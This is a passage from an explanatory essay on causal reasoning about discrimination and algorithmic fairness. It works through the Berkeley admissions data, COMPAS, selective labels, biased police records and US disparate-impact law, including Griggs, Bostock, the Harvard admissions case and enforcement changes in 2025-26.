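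The natural direct effect can be close to zero even if some departments favored men and others favored women, because differences in opposite directions cancel. Departments 1, 2, 4 and 6 together admitted 34 more women than they would have at men's rates, and departments 3 and 5 admitted 32 fewer. Only the difference in department 1 is statistically significant, so these differences may be mostly chance. But Bickel and colleagues pointed out that cancellation could also hide severe discrimination. In their example, an invented department of "machismatics" admits 50 too few women, a department of "social warfare" admits 50 too many, and the campus total looks fair.

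The natural indirect effect is 30.25 − 44.52, or −14.3 points, which is almost exactly the size of the whole gap. If the committees had treated everybody as men, women's choice of departments alone would have produced it. (The direct and indirect effects measured from the same starting point, +7.1 and −14.3, do not add up to the total of −14.2, because women's advantage in department 1 counts for much less when few people apply there.)

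### Kruskal's objection

All of these calculations assume that no unrecorded factor affects both which department applicants choose and whether they are admitted. The statistician William Kruskal challenged this assumption in an exchange with Bickel, published in a 1977 book edited by Fairley and Mosteller. According to Bhadane and colleagues, Kruskal showed that the comparison within departments can lead to wrong conclusions if there is such a factor, for example an applicant's state of residence.

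Suppose a department prefers in-state applicants and also discriminates against women.

| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the state | 100 | 60 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| From elsewhere | 200 | 60 (30%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Together | 300 | 120 (40%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |

A woman's chance of admission is 10 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place. But most of the women who apply to this department are local and most of the men are not, so the department's preference for locals exactly offsets its discrimination against women in the overall admission rates. An analyst without residence data sees a 40 percent admission rate for each sex and concludes that the department is fair.

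Sex and residence can be unrelated in the population as a whole. A second department could attract 200 local men, 100 men from elsewhere, 100 local women and 200 women from elsewhere. Half of each sex would then be local across the two departments. Sex and residence are linked only within departments, because both affect department choice, which makes it a collider. The same mechanism can also produce a gap in admission rates between men and women in a department that ignores sex.

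An analyst who knows every applicant's state of residence can easily adjust for it by comparing men and women from the same state within each department. The published Berkeley table doesn't include residence, though, and residence is only one possible confounder. Bhadane and colleagues suggest that subject-specific technical skills could also affect both where people apply and whether they get in.

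### A test that allows for hidden factors

Most later papers that use the Berkeley example do not address Kruskal's objection. Bhadane and colleagues added a hidden factor U to the graph, with arrows to both department and admission, and worked out what the data could still show. They continued to assume that no hidden factor affects both sex and one of the other variables.

If the committees ignore sex in this model, sex can affect admission only through department choice. Economists and statisticians know this structure well. They call a variable in the position of sex an instrumental variable, because it influences the outcome only through one other variable and shares no hidden causes with either. In 1995, Pearl derived a set of inequalities that data from any such process must satisfy. For Berkeley, they require for every department d that

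P(D = d, Y = 1 | A = 1) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | A = 0) ≤ 1

and that the same holds with the sexes swapped. In words, take the share of all women who apply to department d and get in, and add the share of all men who apply to d and do not. The total cannot be more than 1.

To see why, suppose the committees ignore sex. Then a person's hidden characteristics alone determine whether department d would admit them if they applied. Every woman who applied to d and got in is someone d would admit, and every man it turned away is someone d would reject. Because sex is unrelated to the hidden characteristics, d would admit the same share of women as of men. The share of women d would admit and the share of men it would reject therefore add up to 1. The shares in the inequality are no larger than these, so they cannot add up to more than 1.

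Bhadane and colleagues also proved that when sex and admission each have two values, as here, any table that satisfies the inequalities could have come from a process in which the committees ignore sex. Their three causal definitions of a fair process again all lead to the same test. One of these definitions requires the controlled direct effect to be zero in every department. Bounds on the natural direct effect give a weaker test because that effect is an average over departments.

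They then tested the figures for the six departments using a Bayesian method, because counts from a few thousand applicants only approximate the underlying probabilities. They started with a prior that treated all possible sets of probabilities alike, updated it on the counts, and drew a million sets from the resulting distribution. None violated the inequalities.

Passing the test leaves open whether the process was fair, as equal admission rates do in the simpler model without hidden factors. Bhadane and colleagues therefore call the question "undecidable" from these data. The six departments are a selected part of the campus, which might introduce further hidden links between the variables. Bhadane and colleagues argue that the question would still be undecidable, because allowing for selection only adds to the processes that could have produced the table.

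No set of admission decisions on these applications could have failed the test. The largest sum is for department 3, where 21.3 percent of all female applicants applied and were rejected and 4.5 percent of all male applicants applied and were admitted. The total is 25.8 percent, far below the limit of 100. If department 3 had rejected every woman and admitted every man, the sum would have been 32.3 + 12.1 = 44.4 percent, still less than half of what a violation requires. The other five departments attracted smaller combined shares of the two sexes, so their sums could not have reached even that level.

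The inequalities are so permissive because they place no limit on how strong the hidden factor may be. Even if department 3 had rejected every woman, the process could still have been fair, provided that the department would have rejected each of those women had she been a man and admitted every male applicant had he been a woman. Hardly anyone would believe that the applicants divided so neatly. By Bhadane and colleagues' formula, the controlled direct effect of being a woman in department 3 lies between −81 and +74 percentage points, and the bounds for the other departments are wider still. The bounds for department 3 are this wide because the effect describes what would happen if everybody applied there, and four-fifths of the people in the table applied elsewhere.

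Whether there was discrimination is therefore "undecidable" without an assumption about the strength of hidden factors. If we assume that residence and similar factors have only a moderate influence, a near-zero difference would limit how much discrimination they could mask. But that limit depends on the assumption, which we can't check using the 1973 table.

### What the records leave out

The figures' most obvious omission is applicants' qualifications. Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women applying in the same field were equally qualified, and said that without this assumption a difference in admission rates would not be evidence of bias. They thought researchers could in theory check it using test scores and undergraduate grades, but expected enormous practical difficulties. They also acknowledged that the assumption was false in its broadest sense, because women had less preparation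 in mathematics.

Equal admission rates can hide discrimination if the men and women who apply are not equally qualified. In 1973, a woman may well have needed to be unusually good, or unusually determined, to apply to a department with few women. If the women who applied to such a department were stronger than the men, a fair committee would have admitted a larger share of them, so equal rates would suggest discrimination. Even the 82 percent admission rate for the 108 women who applied to department 1 could be too high or too low, and we cannot tell without their files.

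The data also do not show why women chose the departments they did. Bickel and colleagues pointed to upbringing and schooling, but departments could also have discouraged women by how they advertised their programmes, by having a reputation for treating female students badly, or by paying them less than equally qualified men. All of these explanations are represented by the same arrow from sex to department in the causal graph, and the table is the same whichever is true. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that even if the admissions decisions were unbiased, the outcome at Berkeley can be judged unfair because of what caused the differences in department choice. Whether the route through department choice is legitimate probably depends on which explanation is correct.

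**University policy** could produce a gap without appearing in the admissions data. Suppose an administration gave less money to certain fields because they attracted women. Those departments would have fewer places and would turn away more applicants of both sexes. Within each department, men and women could have the same chance of admission, so every direct effect would be zero, and the whole gap would appear as an effect of women's choices. Adding a column to the table would not solve this, because each row describes an applicant and a budget rule is not a characteristic of any applicant. Finding such a rule would require comparing departments to see, for example, whether their funding fell as their share of women rose. Bickel and colleagues reported that the fields women entered were generally less well funded, but the admissions data contain nothing about how the university set its budgets.

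## Where do standard fairness measures go wrong in practice?

Berkeley's table left out applicants' qualifications and the university's budgets, and no fairness measure could have made up for that. Gaps like these do more damage in automated systems, because people use the same incomplete records both to train a program and to test whether it is fair.

### Leaving out the protected attribute

Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that wants to predict accidents and knows the colour of each customer's car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness. The causal graph is:

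race (A) → red car (X) ← aggressiveness (U) → accidents (Y)

The insurer leaves race out of its model and charges more for red cars because their owners have more accidents. Members of the group that likes red cars then pay more on average, although they cost the insurer no more than anyone else. A model that included race would avoid this. A red car is weaker evidence of aggressive driving if its owner belongs to a group in which red cars are popular, so the model would charge that group less for the colour.

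*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) repeats the usual objection to unawareness, that other features act as proxies for the missing attribute. The red car example has a different problem. Race alone does not help predict accidents, but it helps interpret the colour of a car. If the program could work out customers' race from other features, it would use race to correct the prices. The prices are unfair because the insurer's only feature, the car's colour, depends on both race and aggressiveness, and the program cannot separate the two.

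Chiappa and Isaac give an example with the same graph that is easy to calculate. Students take one ability test at the start of a music degree and another at the end. Musical aptitude, which nobody measures directly, raises both scores. The first test discriminates against women, who get lower scores than men with the same aptitude, but the final test is fair:

sex (A) → first score (X) ← aptitude (M) → final score (Y)

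Set every coefficient to 1, so that X = A + M and Y = M. Let A be 1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers, and let aptitude have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. A program that sees only the first score looks for the multiple of X that predicts Y with the smallest average squared error. That multiple is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, because X and Y share only M, and the variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2. The prediction is therefore

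Ŷ = X/2 = (A + M)/2

A man and a woman of average aptitude (M = 0) will both score 0 in the final test, but the program predicts ½ for him and −½ for her. If the program is also given each student's sex, it can subtract the bias and predict X − A = M, which is right for everyone. Leaving sex out makes the predictions unfair to women and raises the average squared error from 0 to ½.

The rate comparisons would have revealed this bias. Predictions average one point higher for men, which violates demographic parity, and the gap remains among students with the same final score, which violates equalized odds. Of the two predictors, only the biased one satisfies unawareness.

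*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with pass-or-fail tests. Half of each sex has high aptitude. All the high-aptitude men pass the first test, but only 90 percent of the high-aptitude women do. Five percent of low-aptitude students also pass it. Half of each sex pass the final test. A model that knows only the first result gives men an average chance of 52 percent of passing the final test and women 48 percent. With sex as an input, both averages become 50 percent. Ashurst and colleagues prove more generally that if a model minimises squared error and has A as an input, each group's average prediction equals its average outcome, so average predictions differ between groups only as much as average outcomes do.

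Adding sex to the model can still hurt individual women. It raises the predicted chance for women who failed the first test from about 10 to 14 percent, but lowers it from 90.5 to 90.3 percent for women who passed, because the first test is less accurate for women. If the school accepts everyone whose predicted chance is above one half, adding sex doesn't change who is accepted. With or without sex in the model, students who passed the first test are above the threshold and students who failed are below it, so the school accepts 52.5 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women.

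The remedy also depends on the final test being fair. If the final test discriminated against women too, a model that knew each student's sex would learn to predict lower scores for women, and its predictions would be accurate.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about fairness measures concerns an outcome that may be biased in this way. COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used before trial. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counts as medium or high risk. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the ratings with records of who later reoffended. Chiappa and Isaac give these figures:

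| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 52% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| False positives: rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negatives: rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, since both kinds of error disadvantaged them. The developer, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), replied that the ratings satisfied predictive parity at key thresholds. The figures in the table roughly support this. They imply that about 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended. Among defendants with a low rating, about 36 percent of black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended.

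As *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, Kleinberg et al. and Chouldechova showed that a tool cannot satisfy both criteria except in special cases, such as when it makes no errors or when the groups have equal base rates (overall rates of reoffending). The invented bank passed equalized odds but failed predictive parity because of the same conflict.

With base rates of 52 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, consider a tool that has a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent in both groups. Among 100 black defendants, it gives a high rating to 31.2 who reoffend and 14.4 who do not, so 68 percent of those rated high reoffend. Among 100 white defendants, the corresponding numbers are 23.4 and 18.3, so 56 percent of those rated high reoffend. For both shares to be 63 percent, the tool's true positive rate would have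 to be 1.6 times its false positive rate for black defendants and 2.7 times for white defendants, so its error rates would have to differ between the groups.

### When a perfect predictor copies the bias

Chiappa and Isaac argue that both sides of the dispute chose the wrong test, because the records show arrests or convictions and not offences. Police concentrate patrols and stops on a small number of neighbourhoods, which are often poor and non-white. Two people who commit the same offence may therefore have different chances of being arrested. They represent this with two causal routes:

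- race (A) → arrest (Y), through the neighbourhood, which the data do not record
- race (A) → prior arrests and similar features (F) → arrest (Y)

Equalized odds and predictive parity both compare predictions with the outcome Y, but neither depends on how Y came about. If the protected attribute A unfairly influenced Y, a perfect predictor of Y reproduces that influence and still passes both tests.

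Suppose two groups, 0 and 1, each have 100 people, of whom 40 reoffend. Police patrol group 1's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 30 of its 40 reoffenders but only 20 of the 40 in group 0. We then test two tools against the arrest records, one that predicts arrests perfectly and one that predicts offences perfectly.

| | Predicts arrests: group 1 / group 0 | Predicts offences: group 1 / group 0 |
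|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 30 / 20 | 40 / 40 |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 14% / 25% |
| Arrested, among those rated high risk | 100% / 100% | 75% / 50% |

The tool that copies the patrol pattern passes equalized odds and predictive parity, while the tool that treats equally dangerous people equally fails both, because uncaught offenders appear as innocent in the records. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send police, noting that someone with no recorded arrest may still have committed a crime.

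Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, show how easily the outcome can be the wrong variable. Investigators often detect discrimination in police searches with an **outcome test**, which compares how often searches of each group find contraband. If searches of minorities find it less often, police are probably searching minorities on weaker evidence. Predictive parity has the same formula, and people often treat it as the equivalent test for a program. But if the program learned from records of whom police searched, Y is whether police searched someone, not whether they found contraband. A program that imitates the officers perfectly then satisfies predictive parity even if they searched minorities on weaker evidence.

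### What defenders of these criteria can answer

Equalized odds can be useful without being enough for fairness, because it limits how much a tool can add to a gap already in the records. Ashurst and colleagues prove that if the outcome is binary and equalized odds holds, the gap between groups' average predictions cannot exceed the gap between their average outcomes. This is because the gap in predictions equals the gap in outcomes times the difference between the true and false positive rates, which is at most 1. In Broward County, biased arrests might explain the 13-percentage-point gap in recorded reoffending, but the gap in the tool's medium or high ratings was nearly twice as large, at 25 points.

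However, a threshold alone can create such a disparity, even when the score is unbiased. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, applicants with mathematics degrees pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and those with statistics degrees 49 percent. Four in five men have mathematics degrees, and four in five women have statistics degrees. Men's and women's pass rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points, but a model that must answer yes or no accepts every mathematician and no statistician, so its acceptance rates for men and women differ by 60 points. The doubling in Broward County is therefore a good reason to examine how the courts used the ratings, but it is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are biased.

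Defenders can also point out that uneven policing in the patrol example gave the fair tool a lower false positive rate in the heavily policed group, whereas COMPAS had a higher one for black defendants. If policing in Broward County resembled the example, the true disparity would have been larger than the one ProPublica found in the biased records.

The size of the bias matters too. Chiappa and Isaac present their graph as a possible one and do not estimate how much of the 13-point gap comes from policing, although later researchers have split the COMPAS data by causal route. Chiappa and Isaac call the incompatibility of the two criteria irrelevant here, but this is true only if the base rates would be equal without the bias. If unbiased records would still show a difference, the two criteria would still conflict, though less severely. Some outcomes, such as whether a released defendant missed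 a hearing, depend less on the police because the court knows about them wherever the defendant lives.

Chiappa and Isaac's argument is strongest against using the criteria as proof of fairness. Passing them is weak evidence of fairness until someone has investigated how the outcome was recorded. Chiappa and Isaac do accept the criteria when every causal path from A to Y is fair.

### When the records cover only some people

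A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call such outcomes **selective labels**. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants.

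Suppose a bank's loan officers used to demand better credit records from group 1:

group (A) → approved by officers ← credit record (X) → repayment (Y)

The bank now tests a new model on its old loans. In both groups, the model approves 90 percent of the creditworthy people the officers had approved, but only 30 percent of those they had refused, whose records look weaker.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
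|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Would repay, and officers approved | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, the model approves | 45 | 27 |
| Would repay, but officers refused | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, the model approves | 3 | 9 |
| True positive rate in the bank's records | 90% | 90% |
| Actual true positive rate | 80% | 60% |

The model appears to satisfy equal opportunity in the records, but among people who would repay, it approves far fewer in group 1. The records leave out people the officers refused, and group 1 has three times as many of these people. Predictive parity also needs repayment data, so measurements of it can be wrong for the same reason. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity avoids the problem because it does not depend on the outcome.

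Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that regulators who check accuracy or look for a less discriminatory alternative can reach the wrong answer when records lack outcomes for refused applicants. They offer two methods for dealing with this. The first uses approved applicants to stand in for similar people who were refused, so someone whose features gave a one-in-four chance of approval counts four times. This works if approval depended only on recorded features and applicants of every kind had some chance of approval, but it can fail if officers also relied on impressions they did not record. The second method allows for every possible outcome for the refused applicants and gives a range, instead of a single answer, for some measures of accuracy and fairness.

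### Police stops

Selection can also hide discrimination by the people who created the records. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, examine studies of whether police use more force against minorities. Most such studies use records of stops, which leave out everyone whom officers saw but did not stop. The graph has a collider:

race (A) → stopped ← officer's suspicion (U) → force (Y)

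Race may also directly affect whether officers use force. Being stopped affects this too, because officers rarely use force on people they don't stop. Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians, and the two groups behave identically. In each group, 100 people commit a serious offence and another 300 look a little suspicious. Officers stop everyone who commits a serious offence, but stop suspicious-looking people only if they belong to a minority.

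| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped for a serious offence | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, met with force | 40 | 50 |
| Stopped for looking suspicious | 0 | 300 |
| Of these, met with force | 0 | 30 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 20% |
| Force per person seen | 4% | 8% |

Minority civilians face twice the risk of force, and half of the 80 uses of force against them would not have happened to white civilians in the same situations. An analyst with only the stop records would nevertheless conclude that police treat white people more harshly. Controlling for the seriousness of the offence would help here, but real records do not fully capture what an officer saw or suspected.

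*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* gives a related example in which police find drugs on a larger share of the people they stop from one group. Race may affect drug use, perhaps through poverty. Or drug use may be equally common in both populations, and the difference may appear only among people stopped, because race and some unrecorded factor linked to drug use both affect whom police stop. The stop records cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

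To correct for the missing encounters, Knox and colleagues needed to estimate what share of recorded stops of minority civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white. (In the example above, it is 300 out of 400.) They took a figure of about a third from earlier research on New York. Any force in those stops counts as an effect of race, because a white civilian would not have been stopped. They also assumed that police record every use of force, that officers never stop white people in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass, and that force is at least as common in stops that would happen regardless of race as in those that would not.

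For New York between 2003 and 2013, the correction raised the estimated number of black and Hispanic civilians whom police handcuffed because of their race from about 10,000 to about 56,000. It also raised the estimated share of force against these civilians that was discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had set the share of discriminatory stops at 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some estimates for black civilians, which changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions. The method's assumptions are a bigger source of uncertainty. One of them fails if police stop white people for looking out of place in a black neighbourhood, although dropping stops for suspected drug deals gave similar results.

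Researchers need less guesswork if they can observe people whom police did not stop. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 19 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Because the data show how fast people drove whether or not police stopped them, the researchers could compare drivers at the same speed. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to receive a speeding citation. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove. The study therefore measures the arrow from race to entry in the police records, which researchers using only those records have to assume or estimate. The result may not hold outside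 Florida or for people who do not drive for Lyft, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

Insurers typically charge drivers more after a speeding citation, which turns the red car example into a real one:

race (A) → citation (X) ← driving (U) → accidents (Y)

An insurer that ignores race and adds a fixed surcharge for every citation would collect roughly 24 to 33 percent more in surcharges from minority drivers than from white drivers who drove at the same speeds. The Becker Friedman Institute suggests that considering race when linking premiums to citations could reduce the effect of uneven enforcement.

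## Which causal routes from a protected attribute to a decision are unfair?

A causal graph can show that race affects an insurer's prices through speeding citations, but not whether the insurer may charge for citations. That is a moral or legal judgement, and people have reached opposite judgements about graphs of the same shape. At Berkeley, sex affected which department people applied to, and department affected admission. At the Duke Power Company in North Carolina, race affected who had finished high school, and the company required a diploma for its better jobs:

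- sex → department → admission
- race → diploma → better job

Bickel and colleagues took the route through department as evidence that the admissions committees were fair. The US Supreme Court ruled that Duke Power's diploma requirement was itself unlawful.

The judgement can also depend on why the attribute has an effect. The epidemiologist Maria Glymour gives the example of depression. If women suffer from it more often than men for biological reasons, people may feel little obligation to reduce the gap, but the obligation is much stronger if the gap exists because women face more sexual harassment.

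### Two default positions

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points for judging routes. The sceptical view, which underlies their definition of unresolved discrimination, forbids every route from A to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. The benevolent view allows every route unless it passes through a proxy. A proxy is an observable descendant of A, such as a name, that should not affect the decision. Someone has to choose which variables count as proxies, just as with resolving variables.

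A route through a proxy creates only *potential* proxy discrimination, because influences along different routes may cancel out. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore define the actual kind by an intervention. A predictor Ŷ shows no **proxy discrimination** based on a proxy Z if, for all values z and z′,

P(Ŷ | do(Z = z)) = P(Ŷ | do(Z = z′))

If Z is the name on a job application, the distribution of decisions must be the same no matter which single name all applicants are given. One advantage of this definition is that an experimenter can change the name on an application but cannot change an applicant's race.

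Leaving the name out of the program's inputs is enough if the name affects none of the other inputs. If interviewers give lower ratings to people with certain names, a program that uses the ratings has to offset that influence. The definition covers only overall rates. An employer could favour one set of names among graduates and another among non-graduates and still satisfy it, if the two preferences balanced out.

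To see how the two views differ, suppose an employer's program scores job applicants by adding up points. Applicants from abroad score 20 points lower on average, and their country of origin (A) affects the score by four routes, through language skills, work experience, name and commuting distance. The employer's critics and defenders agree that language skills and work experience are resolving variables and that name is a proxy, but nobody has considered commuting distance.

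| Route | Points lost | Sceptical view | Benevolent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → language skills → score | 8 | allowed | allowed |
| A → commuting distance → score | 6 | forbidden | allowed |
| A → name → score | 4 | forbidden | forbidden |
| A → name → work experience → score | 2 | allowed | forbidden |
| Points lost by forbidden routes | | 10 | 6 |

The sceptical and benevolent views disagree about commuting distance because it has no label. The employer has to justify using it on the sceptical view, whereas a critic has to show what is wrong with using it on the benevolent view.

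The two views also differ on the last route. Suppose earlier employers rejected people with foreign names, who therefore have less experience. Under the sceptical view, this route is fair because it passes through a resolving variable, even though discrimination by other employers caused the difference in experience. It is unfair under the benevolent view because it passes through a name. Judging each complete route separately would make these labels unnecessary, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider that tedious in practice and think the labels cover most relevant cases.

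### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes two theories of discrimination under the act. **Disparate treatment** means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. **Disparate impact** means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others, even unintentionally.

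A disparate impact case has up to three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice that causes the disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with **business necessity**.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

In a causal graph, the clearest case of disparate treatment is a direct arrow from the protected attribute A to the decision, but deliberately using names to exclude a group is also disparate treatment. Disparate impact concerns routes through mediators. The business necessity defence is close to the sceptical view, because once the plaintiff has shown that a practice causes a disparity, the employer has to justify the practice.

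The theory of disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River plant only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When the company stopped restricting Black workers to Labor in 1965, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of that department. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor.

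In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The Court of Appeals had found no discriminatory purpose and ruled for the company on the diploma and test requirements. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment because neither requirement had a demonstrated connection with doing the jobs well. White employees without diplomas, hired before the diploma requirement, continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions. The Court said that a test has to measure how well someone suits the particular job, not their general abilities.

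The method that Bickel and colleagues used at Berkeley could have cleared Duke Power. Suppose the company had given a better job to every man with a diploma and to nobody without one. By the statewide figures, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men would have qualified, a gap of 22 percentage points. But there would have been no racial gap among men with diplomas or among men without them. The direct effect of race would have been zero, and the whole disparity would have run through the diploma.

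Under *Griggs*, the main question is whether the mediator is related to job performance. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that segregated schools had given Black workers an inferior education, but said that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. An employer may therefore use a job-related test even if unequal schooling affects the scores. Someone who judges a route by what caused the difference in the mediator could find the same test unfair.

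### Changing one thing at a time

Writers on causal fairness often quote *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 decision by a US federal appeals court. The court described the central question in employment discrimination as whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race, sex or other protected group and everything else had been the same. The decision came from a single appeals court, so it is not a definitive statement of US law.

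In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that firing someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. The Court relied on **but-for causation**, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test, the Court said, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes, so a firing can violate Title VII even if sex was not the main reason for it.

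The test requires a choice about what to hold constant. According to Krishnamurthi and Salib's *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, the majority considered two of Gerald Bostock's traits, that he is a man and that he is attracted to men. Changing only his sex gives a woman attracted to men, and the employer would not have objected to her. Justice Alito's dissent treated sexual orientation as distinct from sex. If we hold "attracted to the same sex" constant instead, changing Bostock's sex gives a lesbian, and an employer with a rule against all gay employees would still fire her.

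The Court's test is closer to a controlled direct effect than to a full counterfactual in a structural causal model, because it changes one trait and holds another fixed. Neither comparison is a full counterfactual, which would also let everything that sex influences change, probably including whom a person is attracted to.

Another Supreme Court passage, from *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020, available from FindLaw), refers to counterfactuals explicitly. A Black-owned television company alleged that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. The Court was interpreting an 1866 law on contracts, not Title VII, and ruled that the plaintiff had to prove that race was a but-for cause. The Court wrote that the guarantee of the "same right" as white citizens "directs our attention to the counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if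 the plaintiff had been white. This passage is easy to misattribute to *Bostock*, because Justice Gorsuch wrote both opinions within three months.

Title VII has a weaker causation requirement. Since 1991, a plaintiff has been able to establish liability by showing that a protected trait was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. But disparate treatment also requires intent, so a direct arrow from A to the decision is not always enough to establish it.

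Title VII also protects individuals rather than groups, which may rule out some corrections that would make predictions more accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics appeared accurate, but the Supreme Court found the rule unlawful because any particular woman might die as early as a man. An employer who adjusted women's scores to correct a biased test, as in the music school example, could face a similar objection, because the adjustment would still make an individual's score depend on sex.

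### The Harvard admissions case

Students for Fair Admissions, a group that campaigned against the use of race in admissions, accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Its expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, fitted a logistic regression to Harvard's past decisions. (A logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of features.) Arcidiacono then considered an Asian American man who was not disadvantaged and whose other characteristics gave him a 25 percent chance of admission. Changing only his race in the model produced these results:

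| Race entered in the model | Chance of admission | Odds compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 25% | 1 |
| White | 36% | 1.7 times |
| Hispanic | 77% | 10 times |
| African American | 95% | 57 times |

Harvard's expert, the Berkeley economist David Card, argued that the model should include other features, such as applicants' interview performance and the year they applied. With Card's choice of features, the disparity affecting Asian American applicants disappeared.

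Changing only the race entry in a regression's inputs, or **attribute flipping**, gives a counterfactual only if race does not affect the other inputs. Suppose a college admits 30 percent of applicants with a high interview rating and 10 percent of those with a low one, regardless of race. Its interviewers give a high rating to 60 percent of group 0 but only 40 percent of group 1, although the groups are equally good. An applicant from group 1 with a low rating has a 10 percent chance of admission. Flipping the race entry leaves that chance at 10 percent, because the college does not use race after the interview.

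The counterfactual also depends on what rating the applicant would have received as a member of group 0. If the interviewers' bias can only lower ratings for group 1, then 20 of every 60 low-rated applicants in that group would have received a high rating without it. A low-rated applicant's counterfactual chance of admission is therefore 1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 10%, or about 17%. Flipping only the group entry misses this discrimination because it leaves the biased interview rating unchanged.

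The same problem affects the choice of features. If race influences interview ratings, the rating is a mediator, and including it leaves the effect of race through the rating out of the estimate. This makes sense if Harvard is entitled to rely on interviews and the question is only how it treated applicants with otherwise identical files, but it would be a mistake if the interviews were part of the discrimination. Including the year of application is less of a problem, because race is unlikely to affect it and the comparison is then between people who faced the same competition.

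An auditor who can run a lender's program can legitimately use attribute flipping, changing the race entry to see exactly whether the program uses it directly. In the admissions case that the Supreme Court decided against Harvard in 2023, Harvard had no such program, so both experts estimated its decisions from past records. An estimated effect of race could also come from a factor missing from the model that influenced admission and differed by race.

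### US enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The U.S. Department of Education says the order aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators on 15 September 2025 to close all pending disparate impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

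In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. The departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and Education followed in 2026. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department will no longer take enforcement action based on disparate impact.

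The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, when it declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that they put pressure on employers to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports for Courthouse News that the office proposed three changes to how disparate impact cases work:

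- An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise.
- A plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not external factors or other practices.
- A plaintiff would have to identify an alternative that is less problematic and serves the employer's purpose equally well.

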